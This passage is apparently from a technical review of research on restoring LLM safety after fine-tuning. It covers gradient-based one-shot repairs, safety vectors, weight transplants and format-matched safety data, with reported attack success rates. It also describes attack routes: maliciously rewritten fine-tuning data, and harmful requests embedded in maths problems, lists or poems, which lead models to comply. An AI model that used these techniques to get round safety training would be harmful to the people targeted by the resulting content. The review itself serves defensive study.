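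*When Safety Routing Breaks* offers a better comparison, estimating one Fisher matrix from the gradients of 100 refusals and another from those of 100 answers to science questions. The eigenvalues of each matrix measure how sharply the model's answers respond to small weight changes in different directions. The top direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science answers, and the top five accounted for 66% and 52%. The estimated rank was 8 for refusals and 11 for science answers. Both skills are therefore concentrated in a few directions, refusal more so. Refusals tend to share more wording than science answers do, which may explain part of the gap.

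### Do different refusals push the same way?

To find out whether one refusal can stand in for many, Zhang and colleagues compared its gradient with the average gradient over their 256 candidates. They measured the overlap between the two sets of output directions:

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}\bar U\rVert_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank} U,\ \operatorname{rank}\bar U)}$$

The columns of the two U matrices are the directions u from the single gradient and from the average. The numerator sums the squares of all the entries in their product. The overlap is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when the span of the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

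For three broadly worded refusals, the overlap was 0.75–0.85 on Llama 2, 0.83–0.88 on Llama 3.1, 0.89–0.91 on Mistral and 0.90–0.94 on Qwen. It was high in every layer and highest in the deepest ones.

These figures need a baseline, because large sets of directions overlap by chance. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, use a measure of the same form and give the expected overlap of two random sets as the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.10 if the larger set has 400 directions and 0.49 if it has 2,000. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their figures with such a baseline. Their three refusals also come from the same collection as the average, which may raise the overlap.

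The published overlaps cover only the broad refusals. A better test would use the weaker examples, such as the malware refusal. If its gradient overlapped less with the average, the account would explain why some examples work better than others.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how quickly the repair converges. Let L(θ) be the training loss, L* its lowest possible value, and θₜ the weights after t steps of gradient descent with step size η. The theorem requires two assumptions.

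One is that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. Near each point on the training path, some matrix H must bound the curvature from above. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ℓ, and its effective rank (the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest) is at most r. The other assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \mu\,\bigl(L(\theta)-L^{*}\bigr)$$

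This means that the slope can vanish only where the loss is already as low as it can go, so training can't get stuck on the way. If the step size is at most 1/(ℓr), then

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^{*} \ \le\ (1-\mu\eta)\,\bigl(L(\theta_t)-L^{*}\bigr)$$

Each step removes at least a fixed fraction, μη, of the remaining excess loss. If that fraction were 0.3, ten steps would leave less than 3% of it. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the minimum is at most of the order of

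$$r\cdot\frac{\ell}{\mu}\cdot\log\frac{L(\theta_0)-L^{*}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of weights does not appear in this bound, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models of three sizes all converged within ten passes.

However, the bound would not contain the number of weights even if the loss curved equally in every direction. If the curvature never exceeds ℓ, a step of size η ≤ 1/ℓ lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared slope, and the second assumption turns this into the same inequality without using the effective rank r. The values of ℓ and μ could still differ between small and large models.

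The theorem also bounds only the loss on the training example, which falls as the model learns to refuse to explain how to bypass security checks. It does not imply that the model will then refuse other harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to build a bomb. Experiments show that it does, and in this account the explanation would have to be the overlap between gradients.

### Adding the repair to the weights

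If the repair is simple, it should be possible to add it to the weights without any training loop. Zhang and colleagues tried this by keeping only the k strongest patterns of the safety gradient and subtracting them from the fine-tuned weights:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\eta \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

They report that 20 patterns were enough to return models to their original level of safety, although they write in the appendix that 50 nearly matched it. On a damaged Llama 2, the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once the strength α passed 0.8, but when α exceeded 1.2, over-refusal quickly lowered task performance. The experiment confirms that a few patterns can replace the whole gradient, but not that those patterns affect only safety.

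An earlier method takes its correction from a comparison of two models. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". The obvious way to isolate safety is to subtract a model's weights before alignment from its weights afterwards, but alignment also makes a model more helpful, so the difference would mix the two. The researchers instead fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. This removed its safety while leaving most of its helpfulness, and they subtracted the result from the original:

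$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If γ is 0.5 and a weight is 0.50 in the aligned model and 0.42 in the unaligned one, the correction to that weight is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.42) = 0.04. In one variant, the researchers also reset a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarged the rest to compensate, which leaves fewer changes to counteract the correction.

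The researchers tested RESTA on models fine-tuned to follow instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, and on models fine-tuned for code and maths. Averaged over these tasks and three existing safety tests, RESTA reduced harmfulness from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with LoRA, a parameter-efficient method, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models. On CATQA, the researchers' own set of 550 harmful questions, harmfulness fell from 33.6% to 12.2% with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.3% with full fine-tuning. CATQA is a less independent test because it was also the source of the 100 questions used to build the safety vector.

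For each type of fine-tuning, RESTA used the same vector on all five tasks. This suggests that different tasks damage refusal in similar ways, or at least that one correction can offset the damage from all of them. This result does not show that the correction is low-rank, because RESTA adds the entire difference between the two models.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *LSSF* by adding only part of the safety vector to the fine-tuned model. They fed 128 harmful requests with refusals through the aligned model and decomposed each layer's outputs to find their main directions. They then added only the part of the safety vector that lay within those directions.

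The number of directions LSSF keeps varies by layer. It keeps enough to hold a set fraction of the total entropy, the sum of −p log p, where p is each direction's share of the energy, as in the ratio above. This gives weaker directions more weight than a threshold on energy would. In the earlier example, the four shares are 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. The top two directions hold 90% of the energy but only 66% of the entropy, so a 90% threshold on entropy would keep three directions instead of two.

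Zhou and colleagues compared LSSF with RESTA on models fine-tuned with LoRA to sort news articles (AG News) and questions (Yahoo Answers) by topic.

| Model and task | Accuracy: no repair | RESTA | LSSF | AdvBench refusals: no repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 91% | 92% | 92% | 9% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions | 68% | 63% | 68% | 20% | 94% | 100% |
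| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 86% | 69% | 85% | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 63% | 25% | 64% | 4% | 33% | 100% |

On Llama, adding the whole safety vector badly reduced classification accuracy and restored only some of the refusals. Adding the reduced version restored nearly all of them with almost no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the useful part of the vector lies in a limited set of directions. But LSSF also amplifies the strongest of those directions, so the improvement may not come only from discarding the others.

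### Copying back selected weights

Other repairs select individual weights or neurons. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) copy a small number of weights back from the original model. They run 256 harmful prompts through both models and average the internal activations at the last token, two-thirds of the way through the layers. They then use the gradient to find which weights to change to bring the fine-tuned model's average closer to the original's. In each of up to 20 rounds, they restore the most influential 0.2% of the weights whose original values lie in the right direction. If task performance drops by more than 5% in a trial run, they start again and undo a fifth of the restored weights in each round.

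Yang and colleagues tested this on 125 models, made by fine-tuning each of five chat models on five tasks with five levels of harmful contamination. The average share of harmful questions answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93%. The number and variety of harmful prompts made little difference. Like the one-shot result, this suggests that a small sample is enough to locate the damage. The prompts don't need written refusals because the original model supplies the target, so a developer without the original weights can't use the method.

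In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues first create a reference model by amplifying the safety of the aligned model. They take the difference between a version trained by supervised fine-tuning and a safer one trained on preferences, and extend it beyond the safer version. They then locate the neurons that matter most for safety in the reference model and compare them with the same neurons after fine-tuning. Where a layer has changed a lot, they transplant the reference neurons into it.

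The researchers tested NLSR on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews on data containing 1–30% harmful examples. Average harmfulness fell from 61.1% to 22.8%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 94.8% to 95.1%. The improvement depended on how the model had learned to refuse. With 5% harmful data, NLSR lowered harmfulness from 56.6% to 20.4% in a model aligned with Direct Preference Optimization, but only from 53.3% to 46.6% in one aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone. A transplant can restore only the safety behaviour that the reference model has, so the strength of the original safety training limits the repair.

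### Reading the damage from outside

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a side network, about 3–4% of the model's size, that uses the model's internal activations to score each prompt for harm. Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. The researchers first trained a side network for each of 18 fine-tuned versions of a model, using both task prompts and harmful prompts. They then trained the hypernetwork on these versions and their side networks. For a new version, they average the activations at each layer over 50 prompts from its task. The hypernetwork turns these averages into a side network in one pass, with no further training.

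On 12 tasks that the hypernetwork had not seen, the average rate of harmful answers on three tests fell from 22–23% to 0.1% or less for Llama 3 8B. Average task accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 68.5%, but accuracy on AG News and Dolly fell by more than three points.

The 50 calibration prompts are not safety examples, so we can learn little from them about how much safety data a repair needs. With only 10 prompts, the side network blocked too many harmless requests. Task accuracy improved up to 50 prompts and then levelled off, while the rate of harmful answers stayed at or below 0.4% at every prompt count. The knowledge of what is harmful came from the earlier training on many models. HyperSafe does support Cao and colleagues' finding, made with a linear classifier, that fine-tuned models still encode whether a request is harmful.

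### Is there a separate safety subspace?

LSSF and similar methods assume that the directions that matter for safety are largely separate from those for other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they built two candidate safety subspaces, each from the strongest directions of a change to the base model. The first change was the difference between the base model and its aligned version, and the second came from training the base model on safe answers alone.

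They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay inside the candidate subspace. The subspace captured about the same share of both updates, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful one. The strongest directions tended to have a larger effect than random ones, but they increased both maths performance and harmfulness. The difference was modest. When the researchers kept three-quarters of the directions in Llama 3.2 1B, the harm score was 3.66 out of 5 with the strongest directions and 3.55 with random ones.

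Next, they mixed 20% harmful answers into the maths data and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the strongest alignment directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, but didn't improve safety any more.

The comparison of whole updates was more surprising. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between maths and harmful training. In the models trained only on safe answers, it was between maths and safety training. If safety had its own subspace, training that adds safety and training that removes it should overlap more with each other than either does with maths. Their opposite effects should not lower the overlap, because the measure ignores sign and would give an update and its exact reverse a score of 1.

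Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations because those for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths prompts. This part of the argument is weaker, because overlap compares the main directions in which activations vary, and two groups can vary in the same directions and still be easy to tell apart. For example, points on two parallel lines vary along the same direction, but a third line drawn between them separates the groups perfectly. The overlap result is therefore compatible with the near-perfect classifier of Cao and colleagues.

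### Refusal outvoted

*When Safety Routing Breaks* challenges a different part of the one-shot explanation, the claim that safety directions cancel the damage because they run nearly opposite to harmful gradients. Opposing gradients can make the damage worse, but refusal can collapse without them. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, which brought its ASR to zero, and then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. ASR rose to 63.4% with randomly chosen examples, 54.6% with the examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data, and 70.6% with another way of choosing low-conflict examples.

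The researchers suggest that fine-tuning disrupts how a model goes from recognising harm to refusing. They converted each layer's activations into scores for words that typically begin a refusal or a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations, one layer at a time, with those of the safe model. The effect grew with depth, and replacing the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. The researchers conclude that the final layer controls whether the model refuses. But the model computes its first word almost directly from that layer's activations, so replacing them is bound to bring back most of the safe model's answer. Yang and colleagues also restored refusal by changing only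 the first two-thirds of the layers, so a repair can start earlier even if the late layers are where the model comes to favour compliance.

In another test, the researchers changed no weights and made each response begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". ASR fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model given 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one given 256. The prefix contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the drop may mean that the models could already recognise them. But a model that has begun with an apology is likely to continue with a refusal whatever it knows about harm. The test covered only harmful requests, so it does not show whether the prefix would also make the model refuse harmless ones.

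Training on a few examples worked too. Ten safety examples brought ASR to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General ability mostly held steady, except that scores on the reading test BoolQ fell by 10.6 points on Llama and 13.0 on Qwen in the fully fine-tuned models with the most safety training.

### Which parts of the account survive?

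The best-supported part of the explanation is that a repair does not have to teach the model what is harmful. HyperSafe's side network, Cao and colleagues' classifier and the refusal scores inside fine-tuned models all suggest that the model still has this knowledge after its safety behaviour is damaged. A few examples can be enough because they only need to make the model act on what it knows.

The evidence also supports the low-rank description reasonably well. Refusal gradients are concentrated in a few directions, and LSSF worked better than RESTA despite discarding much of the safety vector. But low rank alone can't explain why training on one refusal affects so many other requests, because the gradient from a science answer is also fairly low-rank. The explanation has to be that refusals are similar to each other, though the evidence for that similarity still lacks a proper baseline.

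The idea of a separate safety subspace has the weakest support, but a small repair does not depend on it. A short step along shared directions can restore refusal while barely changing performance on a task, though the effect may vary by task. Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss on SQL, maths and dialogue summaries, but when Aliev and colleagues reran the one-shot repair on 12 other tasks, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. BoolQ stayed at 87.2%, while ARC, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. That is below what guessing would give on four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost its knowledge of science. The rerun may have used less suitable settings than the original study. Even so, developers should measure accuracy on their own task after a one-example repair, because good results on SQL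 do not guarantee a small loss elsewhere.

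## Should safety data copy the format of the task?

A model fine-tuned on maths problems may refuse a harmful request in ordinary chat but comply when the same request comes at the end of a maths problem. Most safety data pairs short, direct requests with refusals, so training on it may restore refusal in chat but not on the prompts the model receives in use. One possible remedy is to rewrite the safety examples in the task's format. Another is to have the model generate the safety data, so that the examples match its usual wording.

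### Refusing in chat but not in the task

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, demonstrated the problem on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it for six passes on GSM8K maths problems and one pass on Bianchi and colleagues' 2,483 safety examples, so about one in 19 examples the model saw was a safety example. They tested it on DirectHarm4, which contains 400 direct harmful requests, and on GSM-Danger, which contains 100 prompts that start like a maths problem and end with a harmful request. One GSM-Danger prompt gives the price of beer for a party, then asks for a post urging the guests to hold a drunk-driving competition.

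| Attack success rate (ASR) | Original model | After maths training | After maths training with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | 2.8% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| GSM-Danger | 4% | 22% | 14% |

The safety data more than reversed the damage on direct requests but reversed less than half of it on requests in the maths format. With two other prompt templates, 12–13% of the GSM-Danger prompts still succeeded. Every prompt in that set ends by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour, so the result may not hold for other harms.

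Format alone can also weaken a model's safety. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reports an attack success rate of 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 55.5% after fine-tuning on the same examples with the answers rewritten as lists.

Lyu and colleagues propose fine-tuning without a safety prompt (a standing instruction to be safe) and adding one at deployment, so that the format in use differs from the format in training. In the model trained with safety data, this lowered ASR on GSM-Danger from 14% to 4%. In the model trained without safety data, adding the prompt reduced maths accuracy from 33.4% to 30.0%, still well above the original 20.3%.

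### Rewriting safety data in the task's format

The alternative is to change the safety examples. Here is an invented one in plain form and in the format of a multiple-choice task:

| Format | Request | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Explain how to open a neighbour's locked letterbox and take their post. | I can't help with taking someone else's post. |
| Multiple choice | Which tool is best for opening a neighbour's locked letterbox to take their post? A: a wire. B: a magnet. Output only A or B. | I can't choose an option, because taking someone else's post is theft. |

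The second answer breaks the instruction to output only a letter. Thousands of harmless task examples train the model to follow that instruction, but plain safety examples don't teach it when to make an exception.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this idea in *Do as I Do (Safely)*. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven task datasets, including maths, true-or-false questions and sentence completion. With the usual prompts for each task, the models answered none of AdvBench's harmful instructions. They concluded that ordinary users are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. However, Zhang and colleagues' DataRx experiments later found substantial losses of safety at a learning rate ten times higher.

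In Eiras and colleagues' experiments, the danger came from malicious users, who could rewrite harmless task data to train the model to obey instructions in general. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged at most 0.61% of any rewritten dataset. The researchers tested three such rewrites and compared three kinds of safety data as a defence, all drawn from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. They used the plain examples, the 100 longest examples, and examples restyled to match the user's data. To restyle them, they gave another language model four samples of the user's data and had it rewrite each safety example in the same style, keeping the content of the safe answer.

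The next table covers three of the datasets: HellaSwag (sentence endings), MMLU (general knowledge) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The mixing rate for safety data was 50%. The ASR shown is the highest across the three malicious rewrites, and accuracy is measured on ordinary task data.

| Safety data | HellaSwag: highest ASR | MMLU: highest ASR | PIQA: highest ASR | HellaSwag: accuracy | MMLU: accuracy | PIQA: accuracy |
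|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 51.9% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 55.0% | 81.2% |
| Plain | 63.5% | 13.1% | 77.1% | 92.1% | 53.2% | 82.2% |
| 100 longest | 68.5% | 5.6% | 72.9% | 91.7% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| Paraphrased | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 91.9% | 53.1% | 80.6% |

Paraphrasing kept ASR below 1% in every case, while the highest rates without it ranged from 5.6% to 84.4%. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, about as much as with plain safety data.

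The method also worked with much less data. On PIQA, a mixing rate of 1% usually brought ASR below 5%. Under the most damaging rewrite, the other two kinds of safety data left ASR above 40% even at a rate of 50%. On GPT-3.5, with a mixing rate of 10%, the highest ASR was 56.0% without safety data, 23.9% with plain examples and 0.0% with paraphrased ones. Models trained with paraphrased data tended to refuse more harmless but alarming prompts than those trained with the other kinds, but fewer than the original Llama 2 model, which refused 78% of the 50 prompts tested.

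These results are strong evidence that paraphrasing protects against malicious data. They do not show that it helps a developer with ordinary data, because ASR on AdvBench was already zero. On a second set of harmful questions, plain examples did better after ordinary training. The models answered 14–18% of these questions without safety data, 0–3% with plain examples and 9–19% with paraphrased ones.

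Paraphrasing also has practical drawbacks. A provider may have to rewrite its whole safety dataset for each customer, and Eiras and colleagues warn that an attacker could design training data to make the rewriting model produce harmful answers.

### Changing only the style

Paraphrasing can change wording, length and tone together, so it does not isolate the effect of format. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) isolated format better by adding a fixed phrase to each request, such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to".

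They began with chat models that they had not fine-tuned. When they stripped requests in seven safety tests down to the harmful content, 32 of 36 models complied less often. Mistral-Nemo refused the bare phrase "chemical warfare agents" but complied when asked to create a list of them.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions in one style at a time. ASR rose most when the harmful test requests used the training style, and less when part of the training data had no style phrase. Putting the phrase at the end of the request instead of the beginning made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model learns to associate the style with harmless requests.

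To find out which safety data prevents this, they trained the same model on 10,000 list or poem instructions plus 50 safety examples, varying only the style of the safety examples. Plain examples helped with lists, but only examples in the matching style fully preserved safety for both lists and poems.

The table below adds other styles and two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, to the comparison. It shows the change in ASR from the original Llama 3.1, in percentage points. The harmful test requests use the training style in the first five rows and keep their original wording in the Dolly and Alpaca rows. "Paraphrased" is Eiras and colleagues' method.

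| Training data | No safety data | Plain | Paraphrased | Matched style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | +7.3 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −8.4 |
| Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −4.9 |

Matching the style gave the lowest ASR in every row, but the benefit varied a lot. Compared with plain safety data, it lowered ASR by 18 points on poems and legal documents but by less than one point on Dolly, where people ask for things in many different ways. Format matching therefore seems most useful when nearly all the task's prompts share a distinctive form.

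The matched examples did not stop the model from writing poems. Its win rate against GPT-4o's answers on harmless poem requests rose by 16.6 points, compared with 16.8 without safety data. The model therefore probably had not learned to refuse every request in that style, although the win rate does not directly measure over-refusal.

Paraphrasing did no better than plain data in most rows, which is hard to reconcile with Eiras and colleagues' results. This is possibly because a rewriting model can imitate the general tone of the samples but omit the phrase that matters. Xiao and colleagues also used far less safety data, 50 examples for 10,000, and did not test maliciously rewritten task data.

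They also tested Lyu and colleagues' safety prompt. It limited the increase on poems to 11.2 points for Llama 3.1, but on Dolly the increase for Qwen2.5 3B was 37.6 points, higher than the 29.5 points with no defence. Changing the prompt when the model is used is therefore less dependable than adding matched examples.

### Safety data that the model writes

The data that first taught a model to refuse might be the most likely to preserve its safety behaviour, but developers rarely publish this data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), short for "generative replay for safety alignment preservation", has the model generate a substitute. Generative replay is an established technique in which a network produces imitations of its old training data to avoid forgetting what it learned.

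The method starts from a list of 38 kinds of harm, such as theft, privacy violation and hate speech. For each kind, the researchers prompt the model as though it had already refused such a request, and have it repeat the request. This yields 512 candidate requests per kind. They then send each request to the model as a new message and record its answer.

Next, they clean the data:

1. They remove requests that a small language model finds unusually predictable or unpredictable, near-duplicates, and requests that stray from the intended kind of harm.
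2. A separate safety classifier, WildGuard, checks each answer. It usually flags fewer than 10% as unsafe.
3. For each flagged answer, they show the model the request again, tell it that the request is harmful and ask it to refuse. The refusal replaces the unsafe answer.

Safety examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, or roughly 700 to 1,000 examples per run. Half of them come from requests that the model first answered unsafely, if there are enough such requests. The safety data takes about 13 minutes to produce on one H100 GPU, and a developer can reuse it for other tasks.

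Fang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for treating this data as a stand-in for the original. Suppose that the original safety data draws its requests x from a distribution D and its answers y from μ. The substitute draws requests from D̂ and answers from the model itself, with probabilities P. If C and Ĉ are the two resulting distributions of request–answer pairs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them splits into two parts:

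$$K(C,\hat C) = K(D,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[K\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x),\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first part measures how much the generated requests differ from the original ones. The second measures how much the model's answers differ from the ones it was originally trained on. Safety training was meant to reduce the second difference, so the researchers expect it to be small.

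Another theorem, adapted from earlier work, bounds the loss of safety after fine-tuning. If r is the share of safety data in the mix, the bound contains a term proportional to (1 − r)/r and other terms that grow with the two differences above. A larger share of safety data and a closer match should therefore both help.

The equation is correct, but the evidence that both parts are small is limited. The researchers could check only OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated requests scored 0.46 against the original ones, and the generated answers scored 0.65. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.29 for requests and 0.24 for answers. The generated data is clearly closer to the original, but a score of 0.46 is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the difference in requests is minimal.

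The bound also fails to predict the effect of adding safety data. Raising r from 10% to 30% cuts the bound's first term by about three-quarters, but maths-trained Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded prompts, rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. This does not disprove the theorem, because an upper bound can fall while the real loss rises, but it makes the bound a poor guide to how much safety data to use.

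The main experiment covers two maths tasks, two common-sense reasoning tasks and one medical question task. The table shows the average share of answers that WildGuard rated unsafe on four safety tests. Aegis and BeaverTails are the public datasets that Zhang and colleagues also used for DataRx.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original safety data | GR-SAP |
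|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | unavailable | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | unavailable | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | unavailable | 13.7% |

GR-SAP brought every model below its original rate and matched the real safety data on OLMo 2. Its advantage over Aegis was clear on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, small on Qwen and absent on Mistral. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than one point. The main exception was Mistral, which fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, though its results there varied widely between runs. The study did not measure over-refusal, which is a notable gap because the method trains on so many refusals.

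WildGuard also selected the answers for revision, so the same classifier influenced the training data and scored the results. Before fine-tuning, a second classifier ranked the four models in the same order but rated 23.6% of Mistral's answers unsafe, compared with WildGuard's 37.3%.

### Format, topic or the model's own words?

GR-SAP's safety examples are ordinary chat requests, and they cover the same 38 kinds of harm whether the task is maths or medicine. Its improvement therefore does not come from matching the task's format or topic.

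The researchers tested each cleaning step on Llama 3, which shows where the improvement does come from:

| Safety data for Llama 3 | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| Generated data, uncleaned | 5.9% |
| After removing unusual text | 5.7% |
| After also removing near-duplicates | 6.2% |
| After also removing off-topic requests | 6.0% |
| After also excluding unsafe answers | 5.0% |
| After replacing unsafe answers with refusals instead | 0.6% |

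Safety data in the model's own words had almost no effect until the researchers corrected its mistakes. Filtering the data by kind of harm made no clear difference, since the change was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. But this is a weak test of whether topic matters, because the prompts had already asked for each kind of harm. A better test would leave some kinds of harm out of the safety data and evaluate the model on them.

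The large drop at the end fits DataRx's finding that models learn most from harmful requests they currently answer. But Fang and colleagues changed two things at that step. By replacing the unsafe answers, they added correct refusals and restored the difficult requests they had excluded. The revised refusals are also in the model's own words, so the experiment does not show whether standard refusals would have worked equally well.

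The DataRx experiments compare format with the model's own style more directly. Zhang and colleagues tested unchanged random examples, examples paraphrased into the task's format with Eiras and colleagues' method, and examples whose answers the target model had rewritten in its own words. The table shows the average ASR for each.

| Safety dataset and model | Unchanged | Task's format | Model's own words |
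|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama 3 8B | 7.5% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8% | 9.6% | 20.7% |
| Aegis, Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 30.1% | 39.9% |
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.1% | 17.7% | 35.4% |
| BeaverTails, Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 72.6% | 82.2% |

Rewriting the safety examples to match the task's format worked better than rewriting them in the model's own words in all six comparisons. On Aegis, the better of the two datasets, using the model's own words was worse than leaving the examples unchanged. The much larger improvements on BeaverTails probably have little to do with format, because the safety-trained model that did the paraphrasing may have turned some of that dataset's compliant answers into refusals.

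The benefit of format matching also depended on the task. On Mistral with Aegis data, it reduced ASR from 31.9% to 16.3% after training on multiple-choice medical questions, but after training on code, ASR was 80.7% with unchanged safety examples and 83.3% with paraphrased ones. The safety tests use only direct harmful requests, so they may not measure the main benefit of format matching, which is protection against harmful requests in the task's format.

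Format is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, mainly because Xiao and colleagues changed only the style of the safety examples. The evidence that examples work better in the model's own words is weak, and these experiments hardly test whether topic matters. A developer whose prompts all follow one template has good reason to put some safety examples into it. The quality of the answers probably matters more, since an unsafe answer isn't useful in any format or wording.

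Newer methods instead correct the model's own answers as it writes them. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the model answers a request without seeing the safety policy, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a copy that has the policy in its prompt. This corrects text that the model actually produces, including mistakes that fixed example answers may not cover. *EOPSA* (2026) gives the copy different hints for harmful and harmless requests. For harmless ones, the hint forbids refusals and safety disclaimers, so the training also addresses over-refusal.

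No study here varies the format of the safety data independently of who wrote the refusals. Researchers could separate the two effects by writing each harmful request in both plain form and the task's format, then pairing each version with a refusal from the target model and one from another model. Training on each of the four combinations separately, then testing on harmful and harmless requests in both formats, would show whether the effects are additive and whether safety examples in the task's format make the model refuse legitimate work.

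## When does domain match matter more than volume?

When fine-tuning weakens refusal, safety examples about one subject usually help with others. In Zhang and colleagues' one-shot repairs, general refusals worked better than refusals about a particular harm. The subject matters much more when fine-tuning damages a model's judgement on only one kind of question. A few dozen examples about that subject can then repair the damage when thousands of general safety examples do not.

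### Sound advice in the wrong place

Bakman and colleagues' models showed this kind of damage when they applied advice about research data to users' private data. The researchers call it context confusion and built three pairs of settings to study it.

| Affected domain | What the training answers do | What the test questions are about |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Recommend keeping and sharing research data or open-source code | People's private data, such as that of app users |
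| Gender equality | Select animals by sex in farming and breeding | Fair treatment of people, for example at work |
| Physical safety | Describe real dangers, such as animals jumping from cliffs or soldiers in combat | What people can safely do |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each pair. The researchers then removed the training examples that a judge model rated as misaligned, generally fewer than 1%. A developer who screened the remaining data for bad answers would find almost none.

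In one training example, a user asks whether a wildlife survey should filter out background signals before storing its recordings, and the answer recommends keeping the raw sound. The corresponding test question asks whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background signals. Llama 3 8B recommended asking for consent before it was fine-tuned. Afterwards, it recommended preserving the raw recordings with timestamps, and one reason it gave was that background noise can reveal when people are at home.

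The next table shows the share of misaligned answers in the affected domain before and after fine-tuning.

| Affected domain | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.6% → 29.2% | 3.0% → 43.6% | 3.4% → 51.1% |
| Privacy | 1.0% → 11.9% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 2.2% → 28.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.9% → 18.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% | 25.8% → 31.4% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

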